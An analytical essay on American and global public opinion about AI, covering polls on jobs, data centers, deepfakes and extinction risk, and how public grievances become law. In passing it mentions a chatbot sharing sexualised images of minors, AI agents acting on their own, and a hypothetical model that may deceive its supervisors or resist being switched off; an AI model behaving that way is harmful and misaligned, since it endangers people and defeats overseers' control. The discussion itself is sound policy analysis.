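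Fakes are harder to place in the ranking. Most Americans are pessimistic about what AI will do to online disinformation, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it, but 56% were confident that they could tell a fake from a real recording.

Measured opposition to data centers also depends on whether a poll offers a neutral option. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say they were neutral about new data centers in their area, 30% did, while 49% were opposed and 21% were in favor. Quinnipiac University offered no neutral option and found 65% opposed. It gave opponents three possible reasons, of which electricity was the most common choice, followed by water and then noise, which 41% of opponents chose. The list didn't include other reasons, such as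 distrust of AI companies.

### Complaints in people's own words

A list of possible worries can suggest ones that respondents didn't already have, so the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults open questions in March and April 2026 and recorded their spoken answers. The most common worries, according to the firm's *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. The largest group, 33%, was worried but had mixed feelings.

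Privacy and electricity, which people often choose when a poll lists them, were not among these top worries. Privacy did come up when the interviewers asked about particular AI companies. Perhaps people agree that AI threatens their data when a pollster mentions it, but it isn't the first thing they think of. Many of the interview questions still named a topic, such as war, jobs or Elon Musk, which steered people towards it.

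The interviews covered an incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, shared sexualised images of women and minors. Slingshot Strategies describes the reaction as the most viscerally negative in the survey, and people on both sides of the usual political divides shared it. Harm to children may therefore matter more to people than its absence from many lists of concerns suggests.

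Lack of regulation is a common complaint, though it is about government more than the technology. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Many of them presumably also doubt that it could do the job well, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

Pew asked a different open question, about the first technology that comes to mind when people think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. These answers don't measure complaints, but they may help explain them. For many people, AI means a product they can open on their phone rather than a model that a company uses only internally.

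### Age and party

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but McClain and Park show that it has changed a lot in some age groups. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 65 and over. Two years later, the younger group had reached 55%, while the older group was still at 59%. Over the same period, the share fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

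| Mainly concerned about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Young adults use AI more than any other age group, so unfamiliarity can't explain the change among them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older people. Worry about jobs is a likelier reason. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Younger people also worry more about their own thinking. 67% of adults under 50 told ABC News there was a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

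Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned, though the two parties still differed widely in their trust in the country to regulate AI (Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Pew's September 2026 analysis put Democrats ahead, at 56% to 49%, figures that Roser also cites. Nearly all of the change in that last year was among Democrats.

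Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. One plausible cause is the change of president in January 2025. Some of the worry about AI that pollsters record may be about who is in charge of it.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on some complaints than on others. Majorities of both told ABC News that hacking and job losses were high risks. They differed most on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about work in their own household. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans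 thought the risks of AI were very serious. People can sign up for YouGov's panel, so these exact figures deserve less trust than the others.

More than half of Republicans (53%) told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In the 2026 AI Monitor, a yearly Ipsos survey covering 32 countries, they were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. They were also more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about jobs and disinformation. People in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Yet American workers were less likely than workers globally to think AI would replace them, so Americans seem especially prone to worrying about other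 people's jobs.

Job loss is a common complaint abroad as well. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that also found pessimism about economic inequality. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

Wealth can't fully explain how concerned people are about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. In South Korea, which is as rich as Italy and far richer than Brazil, only 16% were. No more than three in ten adults in any country said they were mainly excited. Many of those who weren't mainly concerned had mixed feelings.

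### Marches and petitions

What people do about a grievance can differ from what they tell pollsters. A photograph in Lippert shows protesters outside OpenAI's London offices in late February 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns over the risk of human extinction, held its largest protest up to then in the city that month, which reportedly drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town reportedly collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project collapsed.

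The petition and march numbers aren't really comparable, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. Turnout at public meetings is a better comparison for a march because attending takes an evening, and some American towns have had to move meetings about data centers outdoors to fit everyone in. The people at those meetings live near the site and, unlike the London marchers, want something a local board can grant.

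An experiment suggests that the type of harm matters as well as the setting. Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Job loss is among the most common complaints in every kind of poll, yet it scored much lower than environmental harms. Americans who are angry about job loss could respond differently.

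### What people ask for

Opponents of data centers have the most concrete demand. They usually want local authorities to refuse permission. A refusal works like an input rule for a single site, and the company may build somewhere else. Someone whose main complaint is the electricity bill might accept a different remedy, such as making the data center pay for the extra power lines it needs.

PauseAI wants governments to agree to halt the training of more powerful models. This would be a far-reaching rule for developers, and it is the only one of these demands that directly targets frontier models.

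People mostly want AI fakes labeled or banned. When Quinnipiac University asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% chose mandatory disclosure and 38% a complete ban. Both would be output rules. After the Grok incident, some people wanted punishment instead, and one woman told Slingshot Strategies that those responsible should all be in jail.

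Children's advocates mainly want to keep minors away from certain products. The advocacy group Common Sense Media, for example, has said that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Such an age limit would change who may use a chatbot but not the underlying model.

Demands about privacy are more relevant to a driver of catastrophic risk when they concern the state. Many of the people Slingshot Strategies interviewed opposed using AI for surveillance of Americans, and some in both parties praised Anthropic for refusing to help the government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Legal limits on such uses could make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. The public is less united on the military. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 51% opposed letting it use AI to choose targets, while 45% supported using AI for surveillance for security purposes and 44% opposed it.

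People are more certain that AI is a problem for jobs than they are about how to fix it. Some people Slingshot Strategies interviewed called for regulation, and a musician objected that AI companies use artists' past work without paying artists today. A smaller share thought the process had already gone too far to stop.

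## Whether the public underweights catastrophic risk

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, only 6% of voters in another poll had put AI among their two most important issues. Neither result alone shows how seriously the public takes catastrophic risk, because the first measures concern and the second measures how AI ranks against other issues.

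Belief is whether someone thinks a catastrophe could happen, and how likely they think it is. Worry is how much the thought bothers them. Salience is how much the issue affects their priorities or their vote. The same person can be high on one of these and low on another. Someone in Seattle may be sure that a big earthquake will hit the city within a hundred years, yet rarely think about it and vote based on housing costs. A nervous flyer may worry about a crash despite knowing that crashes are extremely rare.

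### Worry about human survival

Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not concerned. The poll followed public warnings about AI agents acting on their own, which may have made respondents more concerned.

None of these answers estimates a probability. "Could potentially" covers even small chances, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, since everyone would die. Someone else might put it at 50% but have stopped worrying because there seems to be nothing to do about it. Roser takes the result to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the poll can't show whether people think the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

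The total also depends on which answers count as concern. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults surveyed were concerned about AI dominating humans. The figure falls to 41% without the 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned.

Journalists sometimes report people's beliefs about a risk as worry, or their worry as belief. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). If both articles describe the same poll, as the date and numbers suggest, one of them misreported what the poll measured.

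More people fear misuse of AI than loss of control. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Polls on what the government should do also produce large majorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.

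This is good evidence that people don't dismiss control as science fiction. It is weaker evidence of how they rank control against other priorities, because someone who rates several priorities separately can call all of them very important. "Human control" is also vague. One person may picture a superintelligent system that nobody can switch off, while another may want a human to review a rejected loan application.

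### People who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

The 6% comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

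| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI is likely | About 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | About 4% | About 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who expected extinction, about 7% put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These numbers are too small and too heavily rounded to show a real difference. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would still be about 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%), close to the 2% observed. So expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

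Even the 6% figure overstates the salience of catastrophic risk. Most of those voters did not say that extinction was likely, so they presumably had jobs, data centers or something else in mind.

The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, however. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone behind on the rent would use at least one of them on that. Some voters may think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may agree with an alarming statement in a poll without having thought about it much. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

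### The midterm polls

The gap was even wider in the November 2026 midterm elections. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress. A few days later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that 1% of voters in a post-election survey had named AI as what drove their vote.

The two questions differed in subject as well as form. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, describes the NBC item as "AI and data centers", while Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes it as "AI data centers". On either description, a voter who was angry about a nearby data center but had no opinion about AI could have called the item a crucial factor. Buchanan's figure was for "AI". Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that it came from a remark at a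 webinar, where Buchanan called AI "literally the bottom option". Mills does not list the other options, so it isn't clear whether data centers were a separate choice.

The form of the questions probably matters more. NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues highly. In a survey where each person picks a single issue, one that ranks fifth for most people can get almost nothing, even if 56% would rate it highly when asked about it separately.

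Lundry describes an experiment that isolates the effect of wording. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters, whom it split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those views had made any difference, and asked "how much" only of people who said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss.

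| Poll | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, in Lundry | Rated AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | Rated AI data centers as a factor | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half, in Lundry | Said how much positions on data centers influenced them | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half, in Lundry | First said whether they influenced them at all | 33% influenced |
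| TrueDot, all voters, in Lundry | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC October poll, in Reason | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, in Mills | Named what drove their vote | 1% AI |

The results are more consistent than the headlines suggest. About a quarter of voters called the issue crucial in both the NBC and AP polls, and between 1% and 3% ranked it first in three other polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. American television networks have long shared exit polling, so CBS and NBC may well have used the same interviews.

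Asking people to pick one issue from a list also biases the result, because issues overlap. Reason argues that many people who named the cost of living were partly thinking of data centers and their effect on electricity prices. Likewise, a voter who fears losing a job to AI may choose "the economy". The 1% figure is therefore probably too low for AI as a whole, and the 56% figure is too high if read as the share of people who based their vote on AI.

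None of these questions was about catastrophe. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI, a category broad enough to include almost anything. The midterm polls therefore provide a lot of evidence about how salient data centers are, but very little about the salience of human extinction.

### Whether worry about losing control has fallen

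Some AI safety advocates argue that warnings about extinction have stopped reaching people. Part of their evidence is that worry about losing control of AI supposedly fell from 67% to 36% in two years, a finding they attribute to the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group.

Seismic published a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in July 2025. That survey can supply only one of the two numbers, so the other must come from an earlier poll. The fall is real only if both polls asked the same question in the same countries, chose people in the same way, and counted the same answers as worry. Advocates repeat the claim without giving the question behind either number. A change in the cut-off alone could account for most of the fall, since Verasight's 69% and 41% came from a single set of answers.

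Other polls are inconsistent with a collapse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, a month after Seismic's survey came out, 67% of more than 4,400 American adults said AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism. That percentage happens to match the supposed starting point of the decline, though the question may be quite different. Verasight's survey dates from the same few weeks.

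Also, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a trend that covers most of the period. The share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Worry could have dipped in 2025 and recovered, and opinion in Europe may have changed differently from opinion in America. But without two polls that asked the same question, the fall to 36% is not a good reason to think people have stopped worrying.

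### What researchers and forecasters expect

Saying that the public underweights catastrophic risk requires some idea of how much weight the risk deserves. Experts, the obvious source for this, disagree enormously.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

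Researchers' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When it specified that the catastrophe would come from humans being unable to control AI, the median was 10%, higher than for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of these estimates are not very firm.

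Professional forecasters were less worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, debate threats to humanity for months. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

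Prominent individuals disagree even more widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the field's top prize with LeCun, has put it at 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, has put it above 95%.

Each group has weaknesses. AI researchers know how to build models, but that doesn't make them good at predicting history. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 they gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. The AI specialists also underestimated the chance, though by less, at about 9%. The superforecasters' miss is a reason to rely less on their 0.38% estimate of extinction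 risk, though it doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because extinction depends on much more than how fast models improve. Both surveys are also old, given how quickly the field has changed.

The 27% of voters who think extinction is likely can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%, because the first number is a share of people and the second is a probability. But if "likely" means more likely than not, about a quarter of voters are far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. The other three-quarters could then put the probability anywhere from zero to 50%. Jain also gives no date by which the extinction would happen. Rethink Priorities (2023) handled this better by asking 2,444 American adults separately about the next 10 years and the next 50.

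Asking ordinary people for a number doesn't solve the problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that their answers depended heavily on the format. People who gave a percentage typically said a few percent. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events such as a lightning strike, typically gave less than one in a million. Most people probably don't have a settled probability in mind.

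The public is generally much more worried about AI than experts are. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the AI experts surveyed. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (64%, compared with 39% of the experts). These results give little sign that the public would worry more if it listened to experts.

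### Whether the public's priorities are reasonable

The best argument that people give catastrophic risk too little weight works even if the probability is low. With about 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate implies an expected loss of roughly 30 million lives by 2100, or around 400,000 a year, compared with about 600,000 a year from malaria. The AI specialists' 3% implies 240 million lives, or more than 3 million a year. Neither figure includes the generations who would never be born. By this measure, an issue that perhaps 2% of voters rank highly because of catastrophic risk is badly neglected.

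But hardly any American voters put malaria in their top two issues either. People don't rank political issues by expected deaths, and it isn't obvious that they should when they vote. An issue should affect someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it and the winner could do something about it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job. A voter who is terrified of AI but sees no difference between the parties on AI has good reason to vote on another issue, such as the cost of living.

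The everyday grievances are also much more certain. Lundry cites Consumer Reports figures showing that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had gone up, and that one in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay theirs. Data centers are only one possible cause of the increases. Still, people who have to choose between a problem they already have and a risk on which expert estimates differ by a factor of thousands can reasonably start with the first.

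People do give the risk some weight when a poll question allows it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The CBS News poll likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. These questions mention delay but not the money, jobs or medical advances that might be lost, so support would probably shrink in a real political fight. Even so, the attitude is precautionary and quite close to what many safety researchers want.

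This defence works less well for the quarter of voters who say that extinction is likely but rank other issues higher. If they mean that it is likely within their children's lifetimes, it is hard to see what could matter more. Many of them are probably using "likely" loosely, but any who do mean it are underweighting the risk by their own standards.

It also relies on people being able to change their priorities in time. Someone can sensibly ignore a distant problem if they will have a chance to deal with it once it gets closer. In the discussion of The Argument's poll, Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI a leading issue for the public, and feared that it would take a crisis. If the crisis were job losses, voters might still have time to respond. They would not have that chance after a crisis that killed a large share of the population or left people unable to switch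 an AI system off.

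## How public anger becomes legislation

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a cycle that new technologies tend to follow. Advocates promise great benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and policymakers write rules. Cars, television and the internet all followed this cycle. But the cycle doesn't explain why legislators act quickly on some complaints and ignore others that worry just as many people.

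Research on disasters, risk perception and regulation suggests that a complaint is more likely to become law if it has an identifiable victim, a culprit people can name, and an authority that already has the power to act. It also helps if the law it calls for would place little burden on organised interests and would survive a court challenge. No single theory includes all five conditions, and some complaints become law despite failing to meet one or two.

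### The five filters

The evidence on victims comes mainly from disasters. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studies "focusing events" such as hurricanes and industrial accidents. These are sudden and fairly rare, they harm a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Most of them change which issues dominate their area of policy, and interest groups then try to expand or contain the issue.

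Whether policymakers pass legislation, rather than only discuss an issue, depends partly on the event. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, caused highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised debate.

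People can also demand action on a risk that hasn't hurt anyone yet. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) found that the public's desire for strict regulation depends heavily on dread, meaning how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly a hazard seems. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths more closely, put it 20th. An AI catastrophe would presumably score very high on dread, which is consistent with polls in which large majorities say they want safety standards. But Slovic's finding concerns public demand for regulation, which can go unmet for decades.

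A named culprit gives legislators someone to regulate. Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, illustrates this and is the main example in Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people express a belief, others find it more plausible because they hear it more often, and they then express it too. Some people learn from what others seem to believe, while others go along to protect their reputations. "Availability entrepreneurs" are activists, officials, companies or anyone else who tries to set off a cascade that helps their cause.

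Hooker Chemical had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in Love Canal, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. In 1978, after frightening newspaper stories, a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising her neighbours. They once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. President Carter declared an emergency that August, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Hooker's parent company later paid the state and federal governments $227 million.

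Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody ever proved the site posed a significant risk, so a complaint can apparently succeed politically without being accurate. They also say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been working on a draft of the Superfund law before the publicity began, and Gibbs and the press then created the pressure to pass it.

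An existing regulator can also act without a new statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every American power reactor at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so it could pause licensing and demand changes on its own. The accident therefore affected the industry more than one would expect from Congress's weak response.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the best-known account of who pays for regulation. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out his four types of politics.

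| | Benefits go to a narrow group | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrow group pays** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Entrepreneurial politics looks like the hardest route to a law, but it can succeed even against organised opposition. The companies that would pay have strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each citizen gains too little to spend much time on the issue, so someone has to rouse the public, as Gibbs did. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* calls this kind of politics unexpectedly powerful in America between 1966 and 1994. Wilson's scheme also depends on how people perceive the costs and benefits, so both sides have reason to argue about who would pay.

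Constitutional limits can shape a law before any court reviews it. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws on what people say or publish, and federal law can override state law. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California's motive was economic. If the state had given radiation safety as its reason, the Court would have struck down the ban, because only the federal government could regulate radiation safety.

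### A fake nude and an untested model

Suppose some boys use an app to make a fake nude of a 14-year-old classmate and post it online. In the same week, staff at an AI company start using a new model to write training code before anyone has tested whether it deceives its supervisors. The table shows how a complaint about each event would fare in the United States.

| Filter | Fake nude of a schoolgirl | Untested model used inside a laboratory |
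|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Passes: the girl and her parents can testify | Stops: nobody has been hurt, and outsiders don't know about it |
| Named culprit | Passes: the boys, the app and the website | Partly passes: people can name the company, but it may have broken no rule |
| Existing authority | Passes: police, schools and, for takedowns, the FTC | Mostly stops: no federal agency licenses internal use |
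| Cost to organised interests | Passes: removing images is fairly cheap, and few will defend the app | Stops unless public pressure is strong: a few rich companies face delays |
| Constitutional limits | Passes if the law is narrow | Probably passes, though reporting duties could face challenges |

Laws against fake nudes are hardest to defend on constitutional grounds, because images are a form of expression. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children who did not exist. It left in place the part of the law on altered pictures of real, identifiable children, which nobody had challenged. Legislators therefore have room to protect a real girl whose picture has been altered, but a broad ban on sexual fakes would risk being struck down.

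A testing requirement for AI developers may be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, since it mostly governs conduct. Its main problem is getting started. The harm it is meant to prevent hasn't happened, so no parent can describe it to a committee, and the people who know about the model work for the company. A leak or an incident could change this. The hacking incident involving Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came fairly close to doing so, but the victim was another technology company, which makes a much weaker story than harm to a child.

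Wilson's scheme would class the testing rule as entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would bear the costs and everyone would be a little safer. But this assumes people know who will gain and who will lose, and DeLong mentions the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody does. Frontier AI is such a case. A developer can argue that testing delays new medicines and so harms everyone, while a supporter can argue that it prevents a disaster that would kill everyone, including the developer's staff. Some frontier bills have still become law, including California's SB 53.

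### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear technology shows that people can mobilise against distant harms as well as those close to home. Americans protested against both power plants and weapons, with very different results.

Nuclear power plant protesters had a local target and could object in several places, including licensing hearings, courts and county governments. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The owners finished one of the two planned reactors and cancelled the other. After Three Mile Island, regulators required evacuation plans, which gave local governments new leverage. Suffolk County, on Long Island, refused to help plan evacuations for the Shoreham plant. Its owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service.

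Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. Protest was only one cause. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made construction very expensive. Opponents added delays and helped to stop particular plants, but they did not reduce the danger of nuclear war, and the United States kept more than 20,000 warheads throughout the 1980s.

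The nuclear freeze movement targeted the weapons themselves. It grew out of a 1980 proposal by the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze referendum approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one later that year.

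The freeze movement attracted enormous crowds and won votes, but neither government adopted the freeze. The movement did make arms control politically important, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve for the treaty, because the Soviet leadership had also changed. The power plant protesters got more of what they wanted, but power plants are less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

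An everyday grievance once led to limits on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s and early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests left radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and parents protested. A 1963 treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This dealt with most of the fallout, but testing continued underground, so the development of new weapons could largely continue. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

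### Whether attention is a fixed supply

If people's concern about AI is limited, every campaign about fake nudes or electricity bills could leave less of it for catastrophic risk. Critics usually argue the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' version in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. Two used only Americans (3,000 and 4,800), and the third had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The researchers assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would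 matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value accounts for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

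| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
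| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, so there is little sign of distraction. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third study. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

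These results show only how messages about extinction affect concern about immediate harms. Anyone hoping that public anger will reduce catastrophic risk needs to know whether messages about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, and a chart in their article shows how its members rated existential risks in the third study. But they estimate effects only for the headlines about existential risk.

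*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study as evidence that claims of distraction should generally be presumed false. That seems reasonable for individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once. It is less convincing for a legislature, where committees have limited time and a bill on one subject can displace a bill on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and says the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

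### From everyday concerns to structural rules

Some campaigners hope that everyday grievances will help reduce catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about jobs and children can make AI a more important political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce that risk. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI.

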